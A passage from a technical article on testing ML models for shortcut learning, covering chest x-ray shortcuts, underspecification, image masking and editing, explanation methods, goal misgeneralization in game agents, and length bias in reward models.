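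Errors in the predicted attributes can shrink a gap, just as errors in drain labels can. They may also be related to the errors of the model under test. For example, if both networks perform poorly on blurry images, the patients whose age CAPRA predicts wrongly may be the same patients whose disease the model misses. A tester can check for this using the small set with complete records.

### What clustering cannot find

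A discovery algorithm can separate two kinds of image only if they differ in the information it receives. Suppose the embedding network shrinks each x-ray so much that a thin drain disappears. Two x-rays that differ only in the drain then have the same embedding, and the algorithm can tell them apart only by the model's predictions.

Those predictions still hold some information about the drains. The model in the earlier example catches 95% of collapsed lungs with a drain and 65% of those without, in a test set where 80% of collapsed lungs have a drain. Among the collapsed lungs it catches, 85% have a drain, and among those it misses, only 36% do. But an error audit already starts by separating hits from misses, so the clustering has added nothing. An expert would still have to notice the drains in the original images. Domino's text descriptions would not help, because they depend on the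 same embeddings.

Small subgroups are also easy to miss, because a cluster's accuracy is an average too. Twenty images that the model always gets wrong would barely change the accuracy of a cluster of 1,000. Using more clusters might isolate them, but would also produce many other small groups that look bad by chance.

Better embeddings and more clusters don't help if the data contains no failing cases. If every patient with a collapsed lung in the test set had a chest drain, and nobody else did, a model that detected drains instead of collapsed lungs would make no mistakes, so there would be no failing cases to cluster.

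## When no test case separates the proxy from the target

When chest drains and collapsed lungs always occur together in a test set, a model that detects drains gives the same answer on every scan as one that detects collapsed lungs. Write p(x) for the output that the proxy calls for on case x, and t(x) for the output that the target calls for. If p(x) = t(x) for every x in the test set, then for any subgroup S and any performance measure M,

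M(p, S) = M(t, S),

because M depends only on the outputs and labels of the cases in S. Splitting by age, hospital or scanner therefore cannot tell the two models apart. Neither can a million more scans of the same kind.

A model's mistakes can sometimes show which target it learned. A drain detector will tend to miss patients whose drain is faint or partly outside the frame, while a lung detector will tend to miss small collapses. A tester who had labelled both properties could check which pattern the errors follow. But this requires someone to suspect the drain already, and a model that is nearly always right makes too few errors to compare.

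### When the data do not identify the target

Even a test set with many conflicting cases may not show which feature is the proxy. In *ZIN* (2022), Lin, Tan and colleagues proved a result of this kind for data from several *environments*, such as hospitals or years, with no record of which case came from which environment. They assume that some features, called *invariant*, cause the label in the same way everywhere. The other features, called *spurious*, relate to the label differently from one environment to the next.

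An algorithm given only inputs and labels cannot in general distinguish spurious features from causal ones. If the spurious features are at all related to the label, exactly the same data could have come from a different process in which some of those features are causes of the label.

Their example uses handwritten digits that are either 0 or 1 in shape and either red or green. Each feature points to one of two labels but is sometimes wrong:

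| | Colour matches the label | Colour does not match |
|---|---|---|
| **Shape matches the label** | 63.75% | 11.25% |
| **Shape does not match** | 21.25% | 3.75% |

Shape therefore matches the label 75% of the time and colour 85% of the time. Two different processes, each with two equally large environments, would produce these figures:

| True cause | Feature | Match in environment 1 | Match in environment 2 | Match overall |
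|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Shape | Colour | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| Colour | Shape | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| Colour | Colour | 85% | 85% | 85% |

If we know which environment each digit came from, we can look for the feature whose match rate stays constant across environments. We can't identify it from the pooled data alone, because the pooled match rates are 75% and 85% whichever feature has the constant rate.

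Shape and colour disagree on 32.5% of these digits, so a tester could easily find out which one a model follows, but couldn't tell from the data whether it is the right one. This rarely matters with chest drains, because any doctor knows that a drain is not a disease, but it matters a great deal for algorithms that are supposed to remove shortcuts that nobody has identified.

Lin and colleagues tested several such algorithms on both versions of the digits. In the test images, the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time.

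| Training method | Given the environments? | Accuracy when shape is the cause | Accuracy when colour is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL first trains an ordinary model, then infers the environments on the assumption that this model relied on the spurious feature. This holds when shape is the cause, because ordinary training picks up colour, but when colour is the cause, EIIL discards the right feature. IRM looks for features on which a single classifier works best in every environment. It did well on both versions because it was given the environments.

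In this theorem the features cause the label, whereas in an x-ray the disease changes the image. Lin and colleagues note that the argument also works for other causal structures. Their method uses extra information, such as the date or location of each case, to infer the environments. They derive conditions that this information must meet for the method to find the invariant features.

### Equal test scores from different models

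In the digits example, colour predicts the label better than shape does, so ordinary training tends to favour it. When a proxy and a target agree on every case, they predict equally well, so something other than predictive performance must determine which one the model learns. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data.

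The standard model of an epidemic illustrates the problem. In the early days, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Growth of 0.1 per day could mean β = 0.2 and D = 10, or β = 0.6 and D = 2. Both pairs fit the early data equally well, but 15% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and 1.5% in the second.

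Neural networks can diverge in a similar way. The researchers trained 50 copies of an image-recognition network that differed only in the random seed. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

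The strength of a shortcut can also vary by chance. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of a language model to rate how similar two sentences are. All of them agreed closely with human ratings (correlations of 0.87 to 0.90). To measure reliance on gender, the researchers checked whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" as more similar to "a man is walking" or "a woman is walking", and repeated this for many professions. The correlation between these preferences and the real share of women in each profession ranged from about 0.3 to about 0.7 across the models.

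A developer who retrains a model, even on the same data with the same settings, should repeat the subgroup tests, because the results can change. Ten skin-condition models from one training procedure varied more in their accuracy on one skin type than chance would easily explain (p = 0.03, in an analysis the researchers call exploratory). Ten retina models varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set.

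### The COVID-19 x-rays

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers reported networks that accurately detected the disease on chest x-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) noticed that several of these studies had taken positive images from one source and negative images from another. They built one dataset the same way and a second from more similar sources.

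| | Images with COVID-19 | Images without it |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 408, from figures in scientific papers and from websites | 112,120, from the NIH collection |
| Dataset II | 1,596, from several hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain | 96,270, from one hospital in the same region |

In both datasets, a network could get every answer right by recognising the source. The researchers call this worst-case confounding. Splitting the test set by source does not help, because all images from one source have the same label, so there is nothing to compare within a source.

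Networks trained on Dataset I did well on held-out images from that dataset but lost half of their predictive performance on Dataset II. (This presumably means half of the AUROC above 0.5, since half of even a perfect AUROC is 0.5, which is chance level.) Networks trained on Dataset II also did much worse on Dataset I. The researchers had expected images from a single region to offer fewer shortcuts.

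The researchers considered other explanations for the drop. Simpler networks also showed it, so the size of the network did not cause it. The drop also remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. They were testing the possibility that the published images showed more obvious disease than the Spanish ones, whose labels came from laboratory tests.

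To find the cues, DeGrave and colleagues first made *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted the left and right markers, arrows and other annotations, the edges of the image, or the diaphragm. The researchers then trained a second kind of network to turn negative images into convincing positive ones and vice versa. It changed the haziness of the lungs, a real sign of disease, but also the markers and the image borders. The original networks usually assigned the altered images to the opposite class.

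Finally, they edited images by hand. Swapping the left–right markers between one positive and one negative image raised the predicted odds of COVID-19 by a factor of about a million for the negative image and lowered them by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and at most four of these had a larger effect. Moving the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive images, multiplied the odds by about 700. These factors come from single examples and may not be typical, but the controls make it unlikely that editing alone explains them.

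*External validation*, which tests a model on data from a site or source not used in training, exposed much of this problem, but it can't expose a shortcut that also works at the new site. Suppose technicians take 80% of COVID-19 x-rays and 20% of other x-rays from the front, at both the old hospital and the new one. A model that detects only whether an x-ray was taken from the front has an AUROC of 0.5 + (0.8 − 0.2)/2 = 0.8 at both hospitals.

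DeGrave and colleagues found signs of this. Their networks used the patient's position, which differed between positive and negative images in similar ways in the two datasets. Networks could also recognise the beam direction and the patient's sex at hospitals they had not trained on. The researchers conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19, since half of it disappeared on external data and shared shortcuts probably explain some of the rest. They did not measure how much the shared shortcuts contributed.

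According to the Allen School (2021), the computer science school where the three worked, several hospitals had deployed one of the faulty models, COVID-Net, though it was unclear whether they used it for patient care or only for research.

### Collecting the missing cases

The obvious remedy is to collect cases where the proxy and the target disagree. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital in a study contribute images both with and without the disease.

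Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, show how much difference this can make. They trained one network on COVIDx, a public collection, and another on images from Henry Ford Health in Michigan, where the positive and negative images came from the same hospitals over the same months. These are the AUROCs for detecting COVID-19:

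| Training data | Held-out images from the same collection | Wisconsin | Spain | MIDRC (many US hospitals) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

A developer who compared only the scores on held-out images would choose the COVIDx network, which is nearly useless elsewhere.

Zhang and colleagues also developed a way to check a collection for a suspected shortcut before training a diagnostic model on it. They call the networks that do this shortcut detectives, and they made one for image contrast and another for sharpness, both of which depend on the x-ray machine and its settings:

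1. Take 46,894 normal chest x-rays and divide them at random into two halves.
2. Change the contrast (or the sharpness) of one half.
3. Train a network to tell the halves apart. No image shows disease, so the network can learn only the change.
4. Check that it cannot separate positive from negative images in the Henry Ford data, where no such shortcut should exist. The AUROC should be close to 0.5.
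5. Add the shortcut to one class of the Henry Ford images and check that the network now separates the classes almost perfectly.

The fourth step also helps distinguish the shortcut from an effect of the disease. If COVID-19 changed the contrast of an x-ray in the way the network had learned, the network would separate the classes in the Henry Ford data too.

On that data, networks of five designs had AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.56. When the researchers added the shortcut, all of them separated the classes perfectly. On COVIDx, the detectives scored 0.84 for sharpness and 0.81 for contrast, so a diagnostic model could have used either property. On the Wisconsin, Spanish and MIDRC collections, the scores were between 0.45 and 0.56. Some of these scores differ significantly from 0.5, but the researchers treat the collections as free of both shortcuts, which seems reasonable because the sharpness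 detective they used also scored 0.56 on the Henry Ford data.

Someone has to suspect contrast before using the method, but nobody needs to have recorded the contrast of each image. Like G-AUDIT, the method shows only what a model could exploit.

### Covering part of the image

When new patients are hard to find, a tester can alter existing images, most simply by covering the suspected cue. Physics World's *Deep learning for disease diagnosis confounded by image labels* describes a study by Paul Yi of the University of Maryland and others, who used 40,561 arm and hand x-rays with text labels on them. A network trained on the original images had an AUROC of 0.844 for detecting abnormalities, compared with 0.857 for one trained on images with the labels covered. A third network, given only the labels, scored 0.638. The labels carried some information about the diagnosis, but a network didn't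 need them to detect abnormalities.

A tester who does not know which cue a model uses can cover the target instead. If the model still does better than chance, it must be using something else. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) did this in *Mask of Truth* with 93,203 chest x-rays from PadChest, the Spanish collection that supplied the negative images in Dataset II. They trained networks on full images, on images with the lungs blacked out, and on images showing only the lungs.

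Networks trained and tested on x-rays with a rectangle hiding the whole lung area still detected five conditions well. Their lowest AUROC was 0.74, for pneumonia. A simple model that used only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the x-ray scored 0.60 for pneumonia, so those details do not account for the result. Networks trained on full images also did better on images without lungs than on images with only lungs.

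Some real signs of disease might lie outside the covered area, such as an enlarged heart when only the lungs are hidden, so the researchers asked a radiology resident to read a sample of the images. In images with the lungs hidden, the resident found two of 35 instances of the conditions, one of which was an enlarged heart. The networks were evidently using information that a trained reader does not.

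Covering part of an image can introduce new cues. The outline of a blacked-out lung still shows the lung's shape, which is why Sourget and colleagues also used rectangles. They found a related problem with photographs of the retina, where doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Networks trained with the disc hidden scored 0.58 or less, which suggested no shortcut outside the disc. But when the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area for images of only one class, a network trained on the disc alone separated the classes perfectly. It appeared to respond to the size of the disc, which is not by itself a sign of glaucoma. Covering the disc could not have exposed this cue, because the cue was inside it.

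### Editing one feature at a time

A more flexible approach is to add a finding to a real image and leave the rest unchanged. The violet ink that researchers added beside moles was a simple example. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that edits a chest x-ray according to a text instruction, such as a request for a lung mass. The tool combines RoentGen, an existing generator of synthetic chest x-rays, with a general image-editing model, and needs no further training.

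A radiologist and a radiology resident reviewed 800 edited images, made by adding each of eight findings to 100 normal x-rays. They judged 93% of the images realistic. Six of the findings appeared in 89% to 99% of the images meant to show them. The other two, emphysema and lung nodules, appeared in only 76% and 70%, so the researchers dropped them.

They then used the tool to test four published chest x-ray models. They made six versions of each normal x-ray, each with one added finding, and recorded how many percentile points the model's score for every finding rose within its usual range. If a model detected each finding separately, adding fluid around the lungs should not make it more confident that the patient has a hernia. In all four models, adding one finding raised the scores for others. Ark+ was the least affected model, but adding a lung mass still raised its scores for the other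 findings by 20 to 58 percentile points. Cooke and colleagues conclude that the models partly respond to signs of illness in general.

The edits changed more than the researchers had asked for, which weakens this test. When they requested fluid in the lungs, the readers also saw an enlarged heart in 92% of the images. This is medically plausible, since heart failure often causes both. But the heart also looked enlarged in 35% to 50% of the images for each of the other findings. A perfect detector of enlarged hearts would give those images higher scores, and the test would count this as a shortcut. Unwanted changes to the heart are less likely to explain a higher hernia score.

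An edit may also leave traces that people don't notice. Zhang and colleagues' contrast detective almost perfectly separated real x-rays from fully synthetic ones made by RoentGen. RoentMod starts from a real image, and Cooke and colleagues found no major change in the overall distribution of brightness after editing, but they acknowledge that subtle changes could still affect the results. A useful control would be to run images through the editor without adding a finding and see whether the scores change, much as DeGrave and colleagues compared their marker swap with random patches.

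Edited images can also serve as training data. Cooke and colleagues trained a new model on NIH x-rays and edited versions of them, and compared it with a published model trained on NIH x-rays alone. On held-out NIH images, the new model's AUROC was 0.04 to 0.14 higher, depending on the finding. On PadChest, it was 0.01 to 0.11 higher for five findings and slightly lower for lung masses. The gain may partly reflect other differences in how the two models were trained.

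The new model relied much less on unrelated findings but developed a milder, opposite fault. Every edited image had exactly one added finding, so the model learned that one finding makes another less likely. When a patient had two findings, it tended to underestimate the second.

### Explanation methods as a substitute

If no conflicting cases exist and they are difficult to make, a tester might try to identify the cue by examining the model itself. Methods for explaining a trained model include saliency maps, *concept activation* and *training-point ranking*. Concept activation measures how much a prediction depends on a user-defined concept, and training-point ranking lists the training examples that most influenced a prediction.

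*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested all three on models with known faults. In one experiment, networks estimated a child's stage of development from an x-ray of the hand. The researchers added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one age group. They counted a network as relying on the cue if adding it to other images changed the prediction to that age group more than 85% of the time. They also trained normal networks, for which this happened less than 10% of the time.

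When the testers knew about the tag, saliency maps highlighted it. The maps scored 0.65 to 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map showing only the tag, where 1 means identical. But maps from normal networks, which ignored the tag, scored 0.46 to 0.61 on the same images. In a similar experiment with dog breeds, networks that used the tag scored 0.71 to 0.88 and normal networks scored 0.73 to 0.81, so a highlighted tag was almost no evidence that the network used it. Concept activation gave fewer false alarms, but it detected the tag and the stripes only when the researchers tested for them by name. Neither method reliably detected the blur.

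The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model for use. These are the median ratings for models that relied on a planted cue:

| Explanation shown | Not told about possible cues | Told about possible cues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency map | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 3 | 2 |
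| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 |

The explanations made people somewhat more cautious, but only those who knew what to look for and saw concept activation scores tended to reject the faulty models.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reports a more hopeful result. It measures how much information an explanation contains about whether a model relies on a planted cue, and finds that explanations often contain a lot, though in a form people can't easily see. Software might be able to use this information, but it would presumably need examples of faulty and sound models to learn from.

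*Right for the Wrong Reason* (Sun, Koch and Baumgartner, 2023) compared explanation methods on medical images containing shortcuts. SHAP, which covers parts of an image and measures how the output changes, did better than gradient-based methods, which calculate how sensitive the output is to small changes in each pixel.

Sourget and colleagues used SHAP for that reason and found that their network treated pacemakers as a sign of an enlarged heart, though it also used the heart itself. In other images, SHAP highlighted patches near the edge for no reason they could identify. They point out that a SHAP map may miss a cue spread over the whole image, such as the noise from a particular scanner. It can also highlight the right region when the network is using the wrong feature of it, as with the optic disc, where the network seemed to use the disc's size.

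The label study by Yi and others also shows how much a saliency map can overstate a cue's importance. For the network trained on the original images, 89% of 500 maps emphasised the text labels. But labels alone gave an AUROC of only 0.638, so most of that network's 0.844 must have come from the rest of the image.

DeGrave and colleagues nevertheless argue that hospitals should require explanations of this kind before using a model. Their study supports a narrower recommendation, because the saliency maps only suggested that the markers mattered. The researchers confirmed this by swapping the markers and comparing the effect with that of random patches.

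## Testing agents for a wrong goal by splitting their environments

An agent's test cases are the situations it acts in, such as the levels of a game. A tester can sort them into subgroups, as with x-rays, and can usually make more levels of a scarce kind easily in a simulator. But an agent that does badly in one kind of level may lack the ability to complete it or may be competently pursuing a different goal, and a single score per subgroup doesn't show which.

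### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game, to measure how well agents handle new levels. The character starts at the far left, and a coin lies at the far right. Hitting an obstacle kills the character. The only reward comes from collecting the coin, which also ends the level. A program generates the levels, so developers can train an agent on as many different ones as they like.

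Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always against the right-hand wall. When the coin was elsewhere, the agents generally ran past it. Every training level was an aligned case, and moving the coin to a random reachable place produced conflicting cases.

The researchers also trained a series of agents with the coin in a random place in some of the training levels. Moving the coin in just 2% of levels made the agents far less likely to miss it and run to the end, and larger shares helped more. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that agents learned to collect the coin anywhere, even when they had seen it only at varying positions in the last 20% of the level during training.

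An agent that ignores the coin will still often run into it, so the share of coins collected is hard to interpret without a baseline. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin at the end collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent's small lead may only reflect its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues calculated a baseline by making the coin invisible and counting how often the agent would have hit it anyway. Their agents missed the visible coin slightly less often than this baseline implied, even when the coin had always been at the end in training.

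An agent that runs to the end of a level may have learned to reach the wall there or simply to move right. To distinguish these goals, the researchers made a wall that the agent could walk through. The agent reached this wall in 114 episodes, and each time it went through and kept moving right.

The training method also has a second component, the critic, which estimates how much reward to expect from each position. The critic gave its highest values just before the wall, and the presence of a coin there made no discernible difference. A tester who inspected only the critic would have concluded that the agent was heading for the wall.

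### Two scores for each kind of level

The *return* is the total reward an agent collects in a level, usually with later rewards discounted slightly. A tester can calculate it from a recording of the agent's behaviour for any goal, even one that wasn't used in training. Calculating it for both the intended goal and the suspected proxy is useful in levels where the two conflict.

| Return on the intended goal | Return on the proxy goal | Likely explanation |
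|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The agent pursues the intended goal |
| Low | High | The agent competently pursues the proxy |
| Low | Low | The agent lacks the skill, or pursues a third goal |
| High | High | The levels barely separate the two goals |

Suppose two simulated mice each find the cheese in 20% of the mazes where it is away from the corner. One reaches the corner in 95% of these mazes and the other in 15%. They score the same on the intended goal, but the first has learned the wrong goal and the second gets lost. A mouse could also score well on both goals if the cheese usually lay on the way to the corner, in which case the tester would need different mazes.

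Abdel Sadek and colleagues used paired scores to check that their mice had misgeneralized. The mice that did badly at finding cheese in conflicting mazes scored well there on reaching the corner. They also did well in aligned mazes, so they could still navigate. Walls blocked all access to the cheese in about 7% of the conflicting mazes, so even a perfect mouse could not have earned a full score. The researchers used mice trained only on conflicting mazes as a practical upper limit.

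Some proxies have no obvious return. In another of their environments, the mouse collects keys and uses them to open chests, which are the only source of reward. Training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so every key was worth picking up. Test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. The researchers measured the average number of keys the mouse carried, since more than 3 would be useless.

Low scores on both goals are the hardest result to interpret, because the tester may have suspected the wrong proxy. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, not counting mazes where the red line blocked the way. A tester who had only measured how often the agent reached lines or corners might have concluded that it was incompetent.

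The formal definition of goal misgeneralization compares how likely the agent's path is under a goal-directed explanation and under a mechanical one, and can in principle detect pursuit of a third goal. Langosco and colleagues calculated both likelihoods in a small grid world. They found a probability of over 99.9% that the agent was goal-directed when its path led to the goal's old location, and 7% when it got stuck after the starting point moved. But the calculation considers every possible goal, which quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. Paired returns take much less computation but cover only the goals that the tester thought of.

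### When conflicting levels are rare in training

Abdel Sadek and colleagues call aligned levels "non-distinguishing" and conflicting levels "distinguishing". Their theorem combines the earlier calculation of how little a corner-seeking mouse loses in training with a calculation of how much it can lose afterwards.

With returns again scaled from 0 to 1, call a maze conflicting by at least C if some policy that is ideal for reaching the corner falls short of the best possible cheese return by more than C. Suppose such mazes make up a share α of training and β of use, and that all the other mazes are aligned. We can then construct a mouse that follows an ideal corner policy everywhere, choosing one of the bad ones in each conflicting maze. Its returns satisfy

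return in training ≥ best possible − α,

return in use < best possible − βC.

The first line is the earlier result. The second holds because the mouse loses more than C in a share β of the mazes it meets. Suppose C is 0.5, and 1% of the mazes in training and 90% of those in use are conflicting. Then the mouse is within 0.01 of the best possible return in training but loses more than 0.45 in use.

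A test on 500 new mazes from the training mix would include only about five with the cheese away from the corner, too few to change the average return much. A tester who suspects that the agent learned to go to the corner can instead generate 500 mazes with the cheese elsewhere and measure directly how much return the agent loses.

To find out how often training produces such a mouse, Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of conflicting levels from 0.001% to 10% and tested each agent on 256 conflicting levels. This table gives the approximate share at which ordinary training stopped producing agents with the wrong goal, with the CoinRun result for comparison.

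| Environment | Intended goal | Proxy | Conflicting levels needed in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | 10% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
| CoinRun | Collect the coin | Move right | 2% or less |

The threshold depends partly on how conspicuous the proxy is. In the dish environment, the mouse's input is a stack of grids, and the researchers marked the dish on six of them and the cheese on only one. When they marked the dish on one grid too, ordinary training was fairly robust even with very few conflicting levels. With 0.1% conflicting levels, agents trained beyond the usual 200 million steps gradually learned to go for the cheese, but at lower shares even 1.5 billion steps made little difference. A developer therefore can't assume that 1% or 2%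 conflicting cases will be enough in a new environment.

The researchers also split the corner environment much more finely. They tested each mouse on 122 versions of one maze layout with a fixed starting point, one for each position of the cheese. Mice trained with more conflicting mazes found the cheese in more positions, but some otherwise good mice still missed it in certain positions. An average over all conflicting mazes would have hidden these failures.

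### Searching for levels where the agent falls short

All these tests start from a suspected proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also studied a way to find conflicting levels without one, based on *regret*:

regret in a level = best possible return in that level − the agent's return.

A mouse that heads for the corner has almost no regret when the cheese is there and a lot when it is elsewhere. An algorithm that looks for levels with high regret will therefore tend to collect conflicting ones, even though it has no information about corners. The most elaborate version they tested, called ACCEL, repeats these steps during training:

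1. Generate new mazes from the ordinary training mix, let the mouse try them, and estimate its regret in each.
2. Keep the mazes with the highest regret in a store of 4,096.
3. Train the mouse on mazes from the store.
4. Make 12 small random changes to those mazes, such as adding a wall or moving the starting point, and store the new versions if their regret is high.

If 1% of mazes are conflicting, a batch of 256 would include two or three with the cheese away from the corner. A corner-seeking mouse would do well in nearly all the others, so these few would enter the store, and the fourth step could multiply them. Training on them would reward the mouse for going to the cheese.

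If this search worked perfectly, it would rule out the wrong goal. A mouse that can see the whole maze could in principle have zero regret in every maze. If training brings its worst regret down to ε, its average regret is at most ε in any mix of mazes, however different from the training mix. In practice, every regret-based method tested produced mice that went for the cheese in the corner environment with 1% conflicting mazes, where ordinary training failed. When ACCEL could calculate the best possible return exactly, it succeeded in all three environments, even with only 0.001% conflicting levels.

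In a maze, the best possible return can be calculated exactly because a standard algorithm can find the shortest path to the cheese. Elsewhere, the best available estimate may be the highest return the agent has achieved in that level. This estimate worked poorly with keys and chests, where ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. When chests are scarce, an agent that collects too many keys rarely achieves a high return by chance, so the estimate is too low and the agent's regret appears low.

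When the researchers searched the corner environment for the levels where the agent's return was lowest, about 80% of the stored mazes were unsolvable for most training mixes, compared with about 18% of ordinary aligned mazes. Subtracting the agent's return from the best possible return removes the unsolvable mazes, much as comparing collapsed lungs of the same size keeps a tester from mistaking hard cases for evidence of a shortcut.

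The researchers used the search to train agents, but a tester could run it on a finished agent. It would also find levels where the agent just gets stuck, so the tester would still have to work out what the levels have in common, make new ones of that kind and calculate both returns. The search also needs a source of conflicting levels. When the training mix had no such levels, ACCEL succeeded only if its random changes could move the cheese. The reward also has to be right in unusual levels, or the search will push the agent towards the wrong behaviour.

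### A grid of 276 object pairs

Brown and Young tested every pair of objects from a fixed set, also without first choosing a particular proxy. They trained agents to reach an object of a given shape and colour in a small maze. Some agents had one goal throughout training, while others had a second stage with a different goal. They then placed two objects in each test maze, drawn from 24 combinations of six shapes and four colours, including some that no agent had seen in training. This gives 24 × 23 / 2 = 276 pairs. For each pair, they ran 100 episodes and recorded how often the agent reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps.

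The last figure helps distinguish an agent that lacks skill or interest from one that prefers the other object. For an agent with one training goal, that goal appears in 23 of the pairs, and choosing the other object in those pairs is a mistake. The other 253 pairs have no right answer, but the agent's choices in them show which features of the goal it has learned to pursue. For example, an agent trained on red crosses might have to choose between a blue cross and a red ring.

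With 100 episodes, the margin of error for each pair is up to 10 percentage points. The researchers therefore combined the pairs by fitting a score s to each object, so that

probability of reaching A rather than B = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

A score difference of 1 corresponds to a probability of 73%. These scores are highly accurate on held-out pairs, so 24 numbers per agent summarise most of the grid.

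Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest.

The grid also showed that goals from earlier training persist. An agent trained first on blue diamonds and then on red crosses learned to value crosses but still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, compared with an agent trained only on red crosses. Agents trained in two stages showed the same pattern overall. Earlier training could also keep an agent from fully learning a later goal. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses could find the new goal by its color alone, so it came to value red more but valued the cross shape much less than it would have without the first stage.

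To measure how much the earlier stage mattered, Brown and Young built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. It correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of pairs, excluding near-ties. A version that used only the last stage was right in 77.3%. Ignoring the order of the stages lowered overall accuracy only slightly, to 87.1%.

A tester who looked only at the second stage's training data would have no reason to suspect blue diamonds. The list of possible proxies should therefore include goals from every earlier stage. It is uncertain how far this carries over to larger systems, because all the agents used the same type of network and training algorithm, and each training sequence was run only once.

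### Sentence templates and answer length

Researchers have run similar tests on language models by varying a suspected proxy independently of the task. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied sentence templates, which are sequences of parts of speech such as adverb, verb, noun. If questions about countries usually have one template and questions about music another, a model may use the template to decide what kind of answer to give.

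They trained OLMo-2, a family of open language models, on facts from Wikipedia, with a single template for each type of fact. They then tested the models on the same facts in their usual template, in a paraphrase, and in a template belonging to another type of fact. In the last case, for example, a sentence about a country had the structure that training had reserved for genres. These are the accuracies of the versions trained to follow instructions:

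| Model size (parameters) | Usual template | Paraphrase | Another type's template |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| 7 billion | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| 13 billion | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.40 |

The paraphrases serve as a control because they also have an unfamiliar structure, without suggesting a different type of fact. In the smallest model, paraphrasing alone accounts for most of the drop, so the model may have been bad at handling unfamiliar wording. In the largest, paraphrasing lowered the score by 10 points and the conflicting template lowered it by 54, which is much better evidence that the model relied on the template. A counterpart to the proxy return would be how often the model named a genre when the sentence called for a country.

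This test is harder to run on a finished model, because the tester may not know which templates went with which subjects in training. Shaib and colleagues used the model's accuracy on each template as a guide. When labeling tweets by sentiment, the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2 scored 0.85 on reworded versions of its matching templates and 0.48 on the others. But choosing templates by the model's accuracy can create part of such a gap, as with the x-ray clusters built from a model's scores.

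Answer length is a suspected proxy for quality in *reward models*, which score a language model's answers during training in place of human judges. Reward models are trained on pairs of answers labelled with the one a person preferred. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) split a test set by whether the preferred answer was the longer one, which it was in 58% of pairs. A model that always chose the longer answer would score 100% on these pairs, 0% on the rest and 58% overall. When the researchers trained a reward model to rely less on length, its accuracy fell on the pairs where the preferred answer was longer, rose on the rest and fell slightly overall.

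The preferences in that test came from people, who tend to favour longer answers, so some of the labels may reflect the proxy. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, avoided this problem by using school mathematics questions, where the right answer doesn't depend on anyone's taste. For each question, they had a language model write a wrong answer (184 words on average), a right answer of similar length (171 words) and a wordier version of the right answer (477 words). A reward model that judged correctness should prefer the right answer to the wrong one equally often, whichever version of the right answer it sees.

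None of the five reward models did. An older one did no better than chance when the answers were of similar length, but usually chose the right answer when it was longer. Several newer models had the opposite fault and were more likely to prefer a wrong answer when the right one was long. Their developers had chosen training data to remove the preference for length and seem to have overcorrected. A tester who looked only for a preference for long answers would have missed the newer models' fault.

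*Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) describes a test for models that judge other models' answers. The test pairs long right answers with short wrong ones, and short right answers with long wrong ones. A judge that prefers length will do well on the first kind of pair and badly on the second, and one that prefers brevity will do the reverse. The paper's experiment lengthened only the right answers.

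### What is harder with language models

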